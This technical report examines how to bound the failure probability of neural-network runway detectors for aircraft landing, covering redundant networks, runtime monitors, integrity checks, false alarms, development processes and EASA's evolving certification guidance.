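To justify a lower failure probability for a pair of networks, a team must bound how often both fail. It can treat the pair as a single system, run both networks on the same recorded approaches, and count those on which both are wrong. If there are none in n approaches, the usual 95% bound of about 3/n applies to the joint failure probability. Testing the second network requires no extra flying, but supporting a given bound takes as many approaches for the pair as for any other system.

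It takes 3 million approaches to show that both networks fail together on at most one approach in a million. If each network completed 3,000 approaches without a failure, multiplying their two bounds of 10⁻³ would appear to support the same claim with a thousandth of the data. However, multiplying the bounds assumes that the networks fail independently.

Testing the second network only on the first one's failures does not by itself reduce the number of approaches needed. If network A fails on one approach in 1,000, and network B is tested on 300 of those failures and handles them all correctly, then B fails on at most 1% of A's failures, with 95% confidence, and the joint failure probability is at most about 10⁻⁵. But collecting 300 of A's failures takes about 300,000 approaches, and that many approaches without a joint failure would support the same bound directly. A simulator could produce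 A's failures faster, but the team would then have to show that the different kinds of failure occur in the same proportions as in service.

The final test also needs new data if the team used earlier results to choose the pair. Twenty trained networks form 190 possible pairs, and some of these may, by luck, have no joint failures in a test of moderate size. Versions 7 and 22 look like an ideal pair in Knight and Leveson's data, but a team that chose them from those results would have to test them again on other inputs.

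The team also has to decide which joint failures count. If the system shuts down whenever the networks disagree, the most dangerous case is both reporting nearly the same wrong position, for instance on a parallel taxiway. Two different wrong positions would leave the aircraft without guidance but would not mislead the autopilot. *Towards Identifying and Closing Gaps in Assurance of Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2020) also stresses the difference between failures that only coincide and failures that are identical. In the example with 1% difficult inputs, exactly one of the two networks fails on 0.18% of approaches, so the pair would lose guidance nearly twice as often as a single network gives a wrong position. The probabilities of a wrong position and of lost guidance need separate bounds, because they may have different safety targets.

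Reporting test results separately for each condition can give early warning that networks will tend to fail together. Suppose that two networks each fail on 5% of approaches in low sun, which makes up 1% of operation, and on 0.05% of all others. Each then fails on about 0.1% of approaches overall. Even if their failures are independent within each condition, both fail on the same approach with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 25 times the product of their overall failure rates. A few hundred low-sun approaches would be enough to reveal the higher failure rate in that condition. Similar failure rates across all conditions would not prove independence, since some images within a condition are harder than others.

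Diversity affects whether a system passes a test more than how long the test has to be. Two networks might each fail on one approach in 1,000 and fail together on one in 100,000. In a test of 30,000 approaches, either network alone would probably fail about 30 times and has almost no chance of finishing without a failure. The pair has a 74% chance of finishing without a joint failure, a result that would support a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

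## Adding monitors, other sensors and conventional backups

Two networks that read the same camera images tend to fail on the same ones. Designers can instead add parts that fail for other reasons, such as a program that checks the runway's shape, a satellite receiver or a radio beam. These parts only have to show that the detector's answer can't be right, which is often easier than finding a runway in an image. Their value depends on how often they miss the detector's mistakes, and measuring that takes about as much flying as testing the whole system.

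### One approach through the checks

Durand and colleagues outline a landing system that combines a neural network with conventional software. The network marks the four runway corners in an image and gives each detection a confidence score, and the system discards detections that score below 0.7. A pose estimator calculates the camera's position and orientation from the corners, and a tracker follows the corners from image to image. Finally, a separate runtime monitor rejects results that appear unreliable during flight. It checks whether the score is high enough, whether this is the expected runway, whether the corners fit together geometrically, and whether the position has suddenly jumped.

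The aircraft can also compare the position estimated from the camera images with two conventional sources. The instrument landing system (ILS) uses antennas near the runway to transmit radio beams that mark the correct path. The other source combines satellite positioning with inertial navigation, which tracks movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers.

If the network marks a parallel taxiway as long as the runway but half as wide, it may do so with a high score, in which case the first check does not help. The geometric check probably does, because a runway of the expected size would not look like that from any camera position. But if the network marks a parallel runway of the same size, the corners fit perfectly, and the calculated position is shifted sideways by the distance between the two runways.

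The satellite receiver's position would then differ from the camera's by perhaps 200 metres. With only two positions to compare, the software can't identify the wrong one, so it withdraws the guidance. Unless the pilots can see the runway and land by eye, they have to go around, which means breaking off the approach, climbing away, and trying again or diverting.

### The monitor's miss rate

A wrong position reaches the autopilot only if the detector produces it and the monitor lets it through:

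undetected failure probability = P(model wrong) × P(monitor misses it, given that the model is wrong)

If the detector gives a wrong position on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 100 of those, the result is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per approach.

This formula holds whether or not the detector and monitor fail independently, because the second factor is the monitor's miss rate on the detector's failures. But those failures are rare, so measuring that rate takes many approaches. As with a second network tested on the first one's failures, supporting a miss rate of 1% requires the monitor to catch all of about 300 detector failures, which would take about 300,000 approaches to collect. At Xwing's 400 flights a week, that is more than 14 years. If the monitor misses one failure, the requirement rises to about 474,000 approaches. Testing the whole system directly would take no more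 approaches than this, so splitting the probability into two factors does not reduce the flying required.

Teams can reduce flight testing by feeding artificial errors to the monitor, but the result then depends on which errors they choose. For example, a geometric check might catch every misplaced corner but miss every confusion with a parallel runway. If such confusions make up 0.1% of the artificial errors but 20% of the detector's real errors, the measured miss rate will be 0.1% and the true one 20%. For a detector with a failure probability of 10⁻³, the true undetected failure probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁴. Errors collected from early versions of the detector may also be unrepresentative, since developers tend to remove the obvious ones first.

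One advantage of a simple monitor over a second network is that engineers can often work out from its design which errors it will miss. They can then look for those errors among the detector's failures. If none of the first 30 failures is of that kind, such errors make up at most about 10% of all failures, with 95% confidence.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Some monitors examine the image instead of the network's answer, looking for inputs unlike the training data. A good test score is little evidence of how the network will perform on such inputs. The simplest monitors check a few measurable conditions, such as the aircraft's position or the height of the sun. Cima and colleagues add measures of image quality, including average brightness, contrast and the amount of texture, which software can calculate separately for different parts of the image. They warn against brightening a dark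 image and then treating it as normal, because it may have the right brightness but still contain less information than one taken in good light.

Measures like these would not flag a river with two bridges. More general methods must handle large inputs, since a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress each image into a much shorter list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. It usually rebuilds images like its training data well, so a large rebuilding error suggests that an image is unfamiliar. However, two very different images can have similar compressed versions, so passing the test does not prove that an image is familiar.

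The detector can also be right about an unfamiliar image or wrong about an ordinary-looking one. Suppose that half of its failures occur on unfamiliar images and half on ordinary-looking ones, and that the monitor flags 95% of the unfamiliar images. The monitor still misses 52.5% of the failures, so the probability of an undetected failure falls only from 10⁻³ to about 5 × 10⁻⁴.

Cima and colleagues describe a taxiing system in which a neural network finds the centreline. A monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far to one side, if a conventional vision program disagrees with the network, or if an autoencoder reports an unfamiliar image. The developers did not trust the autoencoder enough to rely on it for safety. For now, it seems right to use detectors like this only alongside other checks, unless a team has measured how many of its own network's failures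 they catch.

### Predicted uncertainty

A network can also learn to estimate its own error, for example by giving a standard deviation with each corner position. These estimates are calibrated if they match the actual errors. For yes-or-no answers, a calibrated network that is 70% confident is wrong about 30% of the time. According to Cima and colleagues, recent neural networks are often poorly calibrated, but developers can correct much of this afterwards using validation data.

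A network's uncertainty estimates may be well calibrated on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones. For example, Daedalean's network was far too confident on runways absent from its training data. A monitor that relies on predicted uncertainty is therefore least able to catch errors when the network is badly wrong but predicts a small uncertainty.

### An integrity check from satellite navigation

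Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, tried to catch such errors with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a method from satellite receivers. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and the time. With more than four, it can check whether all the signals are consistent with one position, and raise an alarm if they aren't.

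For a runway, the four corners play the part of the satellites. Each has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate in the image, which makes eight measurements. The camera's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two measurements are left over for checking. The software works as follows:

1. The network predicts the four corners and their standard deviations.
2. The software finds the camera position and orientation that fit the corners best, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
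3. It calculates where the corners of the real runway would appear from there.
4. It measures the remaining differences in units of the predicted standard deviations, then squares and adds them, with a correction for the fitting.
5. If the total exceeds a threshold, it rejects the result.

If the predicted uncertainties are right, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the chance that a good image exceeds a threshold t is

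false alarm probability per image = e^(−t/2)

A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives one false alarm per 1,000 images. (The algorithm printed in the paper has the final comparison the wrong way round and would reject the good results, but the text explains it correctly.)

Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 training and 1,261 validation images from the first version of the public runway data set that Bougacha and colleagues later extended. Networks using their method of locating corners had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a standard output layer. All of them ran at 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop. The predicted uncertainties were close to the real errors but slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

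The researchers tested the integrity check by calculating the total for every validation image, then repeating the calculation with an artificial error of 184 metres in the position of the runway's far end. The two sets of totals were clearly separated, which is good evidence that the check catches a large error in part of the runway. But even if it caught the error in all 1,261 images, the 95% upper bound of 0.24% on its miss rate would apply only to that one error. The study did not measure how often the check catches the network's own large mistakes.

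The images also left out some of the hardest cases. The researchers cropped each picture around the runway's known location, so the network could not choose the wrong object. The first version of the data set covered only airports with a single runway. The images were split randomly between training and validation, so data leakage may have made the results look better than they should.

More importantly, the check can't detect many errors, because it has only eight measurements for six unknowns. It passes any set of corners that matches the real runway seen from some other viewpoint. A runway of the same proportions but half the size looks exactly like the expected one seen from twice as far away and twice as high. Valentin and colleagues point out that the check works less well as the corner errors become more correlated, and fails completely when the correlation is perfect.

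Other sensors can reduce this blind spot. If inertial navigation supplies the orientation, only three unknowns remain, leaving five measurements for checking. An altimeter would reveal the half-size runway, because the height estimated from the camera image would be twice the real height. To detect a parallel runway of equal size, the aircraft needs a separate source of position.

### A complex channel and a simple one

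Multiplying failure probabilities is unjustified when all the channels are complex, but Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where a similar multiplication is valid. Their idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

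Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that B contains any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. If B has no such fault, the system never fails. If B does have one, the calculation assumes the worst, that B fails every time A fails. The system can then fail only if A fails and B is faulty, so

system failure probability ≤ p_A × p_B

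The two probabilities can be multiplied because A's chance of failing varies with the demand, while B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand. Learning that B is faulty therefore doesn't change the probability that A will fail on a given demand. The failure probabilities of two networks that each fail on some images can't be multiplied in this way, because a difficult image makes both more likely to fail.

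Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extend the argument to systems that run continuously and fail when they don't finish a calculation in time. They replace p_A with channel A's failure rate per hour, so adding a channel B with a p_B of 10⁻³ reduces the failure rate by a factor of at least 1,000. In an aircraft, channel A would be the network, and channel B would be a small program that withdraws the guidance if the camera and satellite positions differ by too much.

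### When the argument holds

The channels must share as little as possible. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for causes that affect both channels, such as a shared sensor or a wrong requirement, and for any remaining doubts that affect both. With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², their bound is about

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand.

If p_A and p_B both fall to 10⁻⁴, the product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays just above 10⁻⁵. Their value for C follows British nuclear practice, where 10⁻⁵ is the recommended limit for common-cause claims. They think 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for the shared causes alone, and that good design could make shared failures rarer still in aircraft monitors. However, a team that claims 10⁻⁹ has to justify each extra power of ten.

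A camera and a satellite receiver can depend on the same data. Both the geometric check and the comparison with satellite positions need the runway's coordinates, and both may take them from the same database. If an entry is wrong, the camera and the receiver can agree on a position that is wrong relative to the real runway. Software that prepares sensor data could be another shared source of error. Littlewood and Rushby cite the October 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor method of removing spikes from one kind of sensor data, in software that had no diverse backup.

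Someone also has to estimate p_B. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for simple software that engineers have verified mathematically, but these values are judgements. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating record of earlier, similar systems as evidence. By the 3/n rule, supporting a value of 10⁻³ would take about 3,000 comparable programs, none of which turned out to be faulty.

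Even proofs can be wrong, so a proof doesn't justify certainty. Burns and Littlewood describe a timing analysis for the CAN bus, a data network in cars, which researchers "proved" correct in 1994. By the time others found a flaw in 2007, engineers had used the analysis in at least 20 million cars. The flaw apparently caused no missed deadlines.

An assessor's doubts about the channels may also be linked. If the detector fails a test because the developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor may reasonably trust the monitor less too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that this problem remains even after the argument above has dealt with difficult demands. One solution is to multiply the two bounds and add the two doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident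 that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that their product is below 10⁻⁸, however the doubts are related.

The condition that causes most trouble for a runway detector is that a faultless monitor must also detect every dangerous error. A reactor's pressure and temperature are closely tied to the danger. A program that checks the geometry of four corners may have no bugs and still accept the wrong runway. Littlewood and Rushby recognise this limit and say that how well the monitored quantity indicates the danger varies from case to case, so engineers have to treat it as a matter of reliability. If r is the probability that a faultless monitor misses an error, given that the network has made one, the bound without shared causes becomes

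undetected failure probability ≤ p_A × (p_B + r)

With p_A = 10⁻³, p_B = 10⁻³ and r = 10⁻², this gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A perfect proof of the monitor's code would reduce it only to 10⁻⁵. The argument can nearly remove the monitor's software faults from the calculation, but r remains, and confirming that r is at most 1% still takes about 300 network failures.

### False alarms and go-arounds

A strict enough monitor can detect almost any error, but it will also reject many good results. Suppose a detector is wrong on one approach in 1,000, and its monitor catches 99% of those errors but also raises an alarm on 1% of the approaches where the detector is right. An airline with 400 flights a week would get about four false alarms a week and one real alarm every two and a half weeks. Pilots who see ten false alarms for each real one may start to ignore the alarms.

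False alarms also add up over an approach. At ten images a second, a 90-second approach has 900 checks. To keep the chance of a false alarm during an approach below one in 1,000, however the errors are correlated, the false-alarm probability per check must be no more than about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. For the integrity check in the runway study, that means raising the threshold from 13.8 to 27.4, so an error has to be about 40% larger to trigger an alarm.

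The result is sensitive to calibration. If the real errors are 20% larger than the network predicts, the same threshold could cause false alarms on as many as one approach in 15. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce isolated false alarms but slow the reaction to real errors.

An unnecessary alarm can be dangerous. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had classified a correct roll rate reading of more than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, treated it as a sign of a failed data connection, and reset the connection. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified.

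Suppressing alarms is risky too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded its low-fuel warning unless both fuel control computers had failed. One of them still registered as working, even though its commands never reached the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms.

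The reactor argument also requires at least one guaranteed safe state, which *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning* lists among its conditions. A taxiing aircraft can usually brake, although Cima and colleagues note that a runway is a bad place to stop. An aircraft in flight has no guaranteed safe state. Pilots train for go-arounds as a normal manoeuvre, but they are harder with a failed engine, high ground ahead or little fuel left, and an alarm a few metres above the runway leaves very little time to react.

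The risk of unnecessary go-arounds therefore belongs in the safety calculation. If one in a million unnecessary go-arounds ended in a crash, a figure chosen only for illustration, false alarms on 1% of approaches would add a crash risk of 10⁻⁸ per approach, ten times the target of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures. Even a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 approaches would use up the entire target.

### Pilots and sensors in fog

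Pilots are an excellent check on the camera in clear weather, because they know what a runway looks like and did not learn it from the network's training data. But they rely on visible light, as an ordinary camera does, so fog can hide the runway from both.

Suppose fog affects 1% of approaches. The detector gives a wrong position on 5% of approaches in fog and 0.05% of those in clear air, or about one approach in 1,000 overall. The pilots overlook 90% of wrong positions in fog and 1% in clear air. About half of the detector's errors occur in fog, so the pilots overlook about 46% of all its errors, and the probability of an undetected failure is 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ per approach. Multiplying the detector's overall error rate by the pilots' average miss rate across all approaches, 1.9%, would give only 1.9 × 10⁻⁵.

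Pilots also have little time to respond to wrong guidance. An airliner on a normal approach descends about 3.5 metres per second, so pilots who first see the runway from a height of 60 metres have about 17 seconds before touchdown to recognise the error, take over and climb.

Radio and satellite signals pass through fog, so ILS and satellite positioning back up a camera much better than a second visual check would. But many small airfields have no ILS, vehicles near its antennas can distort the beams, and jamming can block satellite signals over a wide area. These problems have little to do with what a runway looks like, so they should rarely coincide with the network's errors. The team still has to check for situations that combine the two, such as a diversion in bad weather to an unfamiliar airfield without ILS.

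### How much credit is left for the network

The better the backup, the less the network has to prove. If a catastrophic wrong position may occur at most once in a billion approaches, the requirement on the network depends on how often the backup misses its errors:

| Backup misses, given that the network is wrong | Allowed failure probability of the network per approach | Failure-free approaches needed to support it (95%) |
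|---|---|---|
| Always (no backup) | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | None |

The required test of the network is feasible only in the last three rows, and in all of them the backup provides most of the risk reduction. In the last row, the system would meet its safety target even if the network were wrong every time. An aircraft with such a backup could follow the backup alone. The camera would add convenience or a cross-check, but hardly any safety credit (risk reduction that the safety assessment can count).

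Durand and colleagues divide the work in a similar way in their notional hazard analysis. They allow a missed runway at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per approach, but limit a wrong latitude to 10⁻⁷ and a wrong pitch angle to 10⁻⁹. The network has to meet only the first limit, while conventional systems and checks have to meet the two stricter ones.

Cima and colleagues object to using monitors as a general substitute for assuring the network itself. They argue that if a task is complex enough, a monitor that recognises failures may be as complex as the system it monitors, and that engineers would do better to put the effort into that system. A perfect monitor would detect every failure, but failures could still be frequent, and the aircraft could be left without the guidance it needs.

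Which view fits a runway detector depends on what other guidance is available. With ILS or satellite guidance, comparing two positions is simple, and Durand and colleagues' approach is reasonable. A camera would be most useful at an airfield without ILS or when satellite signals are jammed, but then that comparison isn't possible. A monitor would have to judge from the images whether the network has found the right runway, which is nearly the same task as finding it.

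## Development practice and what regulators accept as evidence

Before a network's final test, developers write requirements, collect images, train the network, and have other people check the result. Doing this well can remove errors that a test of any practical length would miss, and it can ensure that the test measures the right thing, but it doesn't produce a failure probability. EASA therefore asks for evidence from both development and testing, and for now it plans to accept learned components only where a failure would be major at worst.

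### Why software assurance stops at the weights

Developers trace conventional avionics software to its requirements in both directions to find required functions that the code lacks and functions in the code that no requirement calls for.

Durand and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't work for a network. A network has millions of weights, and different ones matter for different images, so engineers can't trace the effect of any single weight. The weights come from example images, whereas engineers derive the constants in a conventional tracking filter from physics or requirements. The layers also turn each image into intermediate quantities that people can't interpret.

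The loss of the second check is probably more serious. A detector that uses a nearby hangar to locate the runway threshold has learned an unintended function, but engineers can't find that function by reviewing individual lines of code.

Test coverage fails for a related reason. The program that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so one image can execute nearly every line of it. Testers could count combinations of active neurons instead, but 1,000 neurons that are each on or off have up to 10³⁰¹ combinations. Even three billion approaches with 540 images each would cover at most 1.6 × 10¹² of them.

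The usual methods still work for the software around the network. For example, if the position calculation mishandled western longitudes, a test flown only in Switzerland would never reveal the mistake, but a reviewer who compared the code with its requirements might find it in minutes.

### The W-shaped process step by step

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down the left side and tests up the right. EASA and Daedalean extended this to a W in their first joint project, which ended in 2020. In the first V, engineers train and check the network, and in the second they put it on the aircraft's computer and check it again. EASA called the process a "key enabler" for certifying machine learning in safety-critical applications.

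Cima and colleagues describe the nine steps below. The errors in the last column are illustrations for a runway detector.

| Step | What engineers do | An error the step could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements management | Pass the system's requirements down to the learned component | No requirement covers two parallel runways in view |
| 2. Data management | Collect, label and process images for the three data sets | Annotators marked the paved shoulder as the runway edge |
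| 3. Learning process management | Choose the metrics, candidate networks, selection method and training environment | The chosen score hides rare but large errors |
| 4. Model training | Train and validate repeatedly to find the best network | The network does well on training runways and badly on others |
| 5. Learning process verification | Run the chosen network on the test set and study its failures | The detector misses too many runways at night |
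| 6. Model implementation | Convert the network for the aircraft's computer | The computer doesn't support one of the network's operations |
| 7. Inference model verification and integration | Check speed, memory use and accuracy after conversion | Rounded weights move the far corners by several pixels |
| 8. Independent data and learning verification | Check how the team used the data and whether they match the requirements | Images from one landing are in both the training and test sets |
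| 9. Requirements verification | Check the subsystem against its original requirements | The tracking filter hides a long gap in detections |

Steps 5 and 7 measure performance, while most of the others help determine whether the measurement is valid. Suppose a detector completes 30,000 test approaches without a failure, and the independent check then shows that 20,000 of them share images with the training set. Only 10,000 approaches still count, so the 95% upper bound on the failure probability per approach rises from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴.

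Cima and colleagues also correct a passage in the first project's report that could suggest using the test set during step 4.

The steps can share a mistake, much as redundant channels can. If the requirements omit low sun, the engineers may not collect images of it, the test may not include it, and the independent check will compare the data with the same incomplete requirements. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's guidelines require proof that the data leave no critical gaps within the defined operational design domain. Such proof would be valuable, but it can't reveal a condition the definition omits.

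### Xwing's comparison with hardware

In 2023, Durand and colleagues at Xwing proposed treating the network as a black box and qualifying it by its measured performance, much as manufacturers qualify hardware. They argue that network designs are too numerous and change too quickly for regulators to certify each one. In their view, allowing only networks that people can interpret would rule out more accurate ones, which could make flying less safe. They accept that studying the inner layers may help with debugging, but consider it unnecessary for certification, where the performance of the whole system matters.

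On this view, the only records certification requires are the certification data set and the design, settings and weights needed to rebuild the network. Durand and colleagues encourage developers to track the training data too, but say this may matter less for certification.

Testing a network resembles testing hardware in one respect. A pump manufacturer can measure a failure rate without calculating the stress on every bearing, and the result applies to a stated range of temperatures and vibration. Similarly, a test can bound a network's failure probability for a stated mix of images, regardless of how its developers trained it.

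Pumps usually wear out one at a time, but a network's errors affect every aircraft that meets the same condition. If the first snow of winter falls on 20 airports in one morning, the whole fleet could lose its camera guidance within hours. The average failure probability per approach might still meet the target, but many aircraft would need another source of guidance at the same time.

Hardware engineers can also shorten some tests by running parts hotter than normal, because they know how heat speeds up ageing. Nobody has a comparable rule for images, so one approach in thick fog can't be counted as a hundred approaches in haze.

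Manufacturers don't qualify complex hardware by its failure rate alone, since a design mistake can affect every unit. Besides testing, Xwing's proposal requires software development practices suited to the component's assurance level and places conventional monitors around the neural network.

The remaining disagreement is mainly about how much evidence the training process must provide. Xwing's position has a weakness, because Durand and colleagues also want applicants to confirm that developers never used the certification images. A team can hardly show this without a record of the images it used. Traceable training data therefore seems necessary even for a black-box test.

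### Why EASA wants more than a failure estimate

EASA agrees that an applicant should estimate the failure probability, but does not consider the estimate enough. Its fullest published guidance is Issue 02 of the concept paper for Level 1 and 2 machine learning applications (March 2024). In it, EASA also asks for "learning assurance", which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the component performs well enough on new data and under disturbances.

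Part of the reason is how EASA divides uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as camera noise or inconsistent labels, and more images won't remove it completely. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, for instance when the training images don't cover the whole operational design domain. EASA requires applicants to account for aleatory uncertainty in their safety calculations but leaves epistemic uncertainty to learning assurance.

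If the test set contains no snow, for example, someone has to find that gap by examining the data. Finding it might prevent more failures than another 30,000 test approaches in clear weather, even though it doesn't produce a failure rate.

Xwing's engineers could reply that nobody has measured how much most of these activities reduce failures. A team might spend a year explaining its network's inner layers without changing the failure probability. EASA concedes that some of its objectives may not be achievable with current technology, and Werner and colleagues note that the agency doesn't specify which tools and processes to use. An applicant could therefore do a lot of work without knowing whether EASA will accept it.

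This objection is fair for some activities, particularly explaining a network's inner layers, but much weaker for checks on data and labels, which can find specific errors that bias the test. If the data are representative, testing can provide most of the evidence for a target failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach, but at 10⁻⁷ the team would have to rely much more on process evidence whose effect it can't measure.

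### Whether a good process can yield a failure rate

Conventional software assurance gives no failure rate. According to EASA, safety assessors assume that a recognised development process makes serious software errors unlikely enough, but they do not quantify that likelihood.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft industry standard, applies this view to learned components. It comes from SAE International and EUROCAE, standards bodies whose members include manufacturers and authorities. The draft treats a deployed model as software, which is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". Only the supporting equipment, such as sensors, processors and memory, is treated as hardware that can fail randomly.

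But hardly any vision network is free of mistakes, so "correct" has to allow for some. The committee's presentation also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. So even if the decision is yes or no, it depends on a measured error rate.

The best reply to the claim that process can't yield a failure rate is that good development should at least raise an assessor's prior confidence, as in conservative Bayesian inference. Inspections can sometimes produce numbers too. Suppose that two inspectors independently check the same 5,000 labels. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The second inspector found half of the first one's errors, so a simple estimate is that each inspector's list can be scaled up to a total of

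20 × 25 / 10 = 50 errors

The inspectors found 35 different errors between them, which leaves about 15 undiscovered. This estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to find and that the inspectors miss them independently. If both miss the same subtle errors, more than 15 remain.

Even a correct count of the wrong labels would not give the detector's failure probability. Fifteen wrong labels might have no effect on training, or they might all show the same unusual runway and teach the network to misplace it. The inspection is a good reason to correct the labels and perhaps to check more of them, but the team still has to test the detector to estimate how often it fails.

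### From a score to a number in the safety assessment

EASA outlines how an applicant could turn a network's scores into failure probabilities. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. Describe the network's inputs and outputs, the processing around it and the ways it can fail.
2. Choose metrics that reflect those failures, and set the thresholds needed to meet the safety targets.
3. Estimate how much worse the network may do on new data, and add that as a margin.
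4. Convert the result into a probability for each kind of failure.
5. Work out how later processing, such as a tracking filter, changes those probabilities.
6. Study the conditions with the largest errors, then limit the component's use or add protection.

The second step rules out many common scores, such as average precision. Durand and colleagues' best detector scored 0.89 for the box around the runway and 0.99 for its corners, but engineers can't enter either figure in a fault tree.

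The third step can require far too much data if the team uses a loose bound such as Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a detector fails on 2 × 10⁻⁵ of the approaches used in development, and the team plans for a failure rate of at most 8 × 10⁻⁵ in operation. Confirming that margin with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 416 million independent approaches. With the exact binomial bound, about 37,000 new approaches would be enough to support 8 × 10⁻⁵ if the detector failed on none of them.

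EASA allows applicants to estimate the margin from either the network's complexity or its results on evaluation data. For a large network, only the estimate from evaluation data is likely to be practical. If the margin is still too large, the agency suggests restricting the learning process or changing the system architecture. It also warns that these errors are averages, and that connecting machine learning probabilities with safety analysis remains difficult.

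Where a design relies on duplicated components being independent, EASA suggests checking that their errors are uncorrelated. For rare failures, that check takes about as many landing approaches as testing the pair directly.

The team has to examine large position errors separately. Checking ordinary errors would be quicker but could mislead, because two detectors might make unrelated errors of a metre or less on clear days and both be wrong by 50 metres in snow. The many small errors could dominate the measured correlation and hide the shared failures.

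### Limits on criticality

EASA does not yet accept learned components for the most critical functions, however good their test results. For supervised learning, which uses labelled training data, EASA will initially accept only components with no items at development assurance level A or B, so the highest level allowed is C, which corresponds to major failures. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D.

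A monitor that uses an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar images usually learns without labels, so EASA would probably limit it to level D even if the runway detector it protects could be developed to level C.

EASA cites limited experience and missing methods as the reasons for its limits, which it plans to revisit. The limits also roughly match what testing can show. For a major failure on a large aeroplane, the target is about 10⁻⁵, which takes about 300,000 failure-free approaches to support. A fleet flying 1,000 approaches a day could collect them in 300 days. The target for a hazardous failure, 10⁻⁷, would take the same fleet about 82 years.

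In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes assign a lower assurance level to an item because an independent one backs it up. EASA doesn't allow this for items within a learned component, so redundancy there does not avoid the limit. Its text seems to allow conventional backups elsewhere in the aircraft to lower the level of the component as a whole. Xwing's notional design uses this approach, with conventional systems protecting against catastrophic attitude errors and the runway detector at level C.

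Monitors and other protections can make up for some gaps in learning assurance or explainability, but not for an incomplete safety assessment. For example, an applicant who adds a second network must still work out what happens when the detector reports the wrong runway.

Separately, EASA sorts applications by how much authority they have:

| Level | Relationship with people | Example with a runway detector |
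|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | People make the decisions | It marks the runway on the pilots' display |
| 2: human-AI teaming | The system can decide and act, while people can intervene at any time | It guides an automatic landing that the pilots can stop |
| 3: advanced automation | People have limited oversight, or none | It helps land a cargo aircraft under remote supervision |

These levels do not measure severity, because a display can be dangerous if pilots depend on it in fog, and an automatic action may have little effect on safety. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it probably excludes aircraft with no pilot on board.

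### Rules still in preparation

Issue 02 is guidance, not law, although EASA can refer to it in a certification project. EASA (2026) summarised its later work for a September conference of aviation authorities. The rules and standards that would apply to a learned vision system are at different stages:

| Text | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2, supervised and some unsupervised learning |
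| EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Published in November 2025, comments closed in March 2026 | General requirements for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026, comments due by 12 August | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| EASA's second proposed rules | Planned for 2026, still awaited in September | Adapts the general requirements to each area of aviation |
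| ARP6983 / ED-324 | In draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 | Supervised learning that stops before service, up to level C |

EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 is meant to bring the European Union's AI Act into aviation rules. EASA says the proposal should maintain the current level of safety. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as independent of any particular technology. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning.

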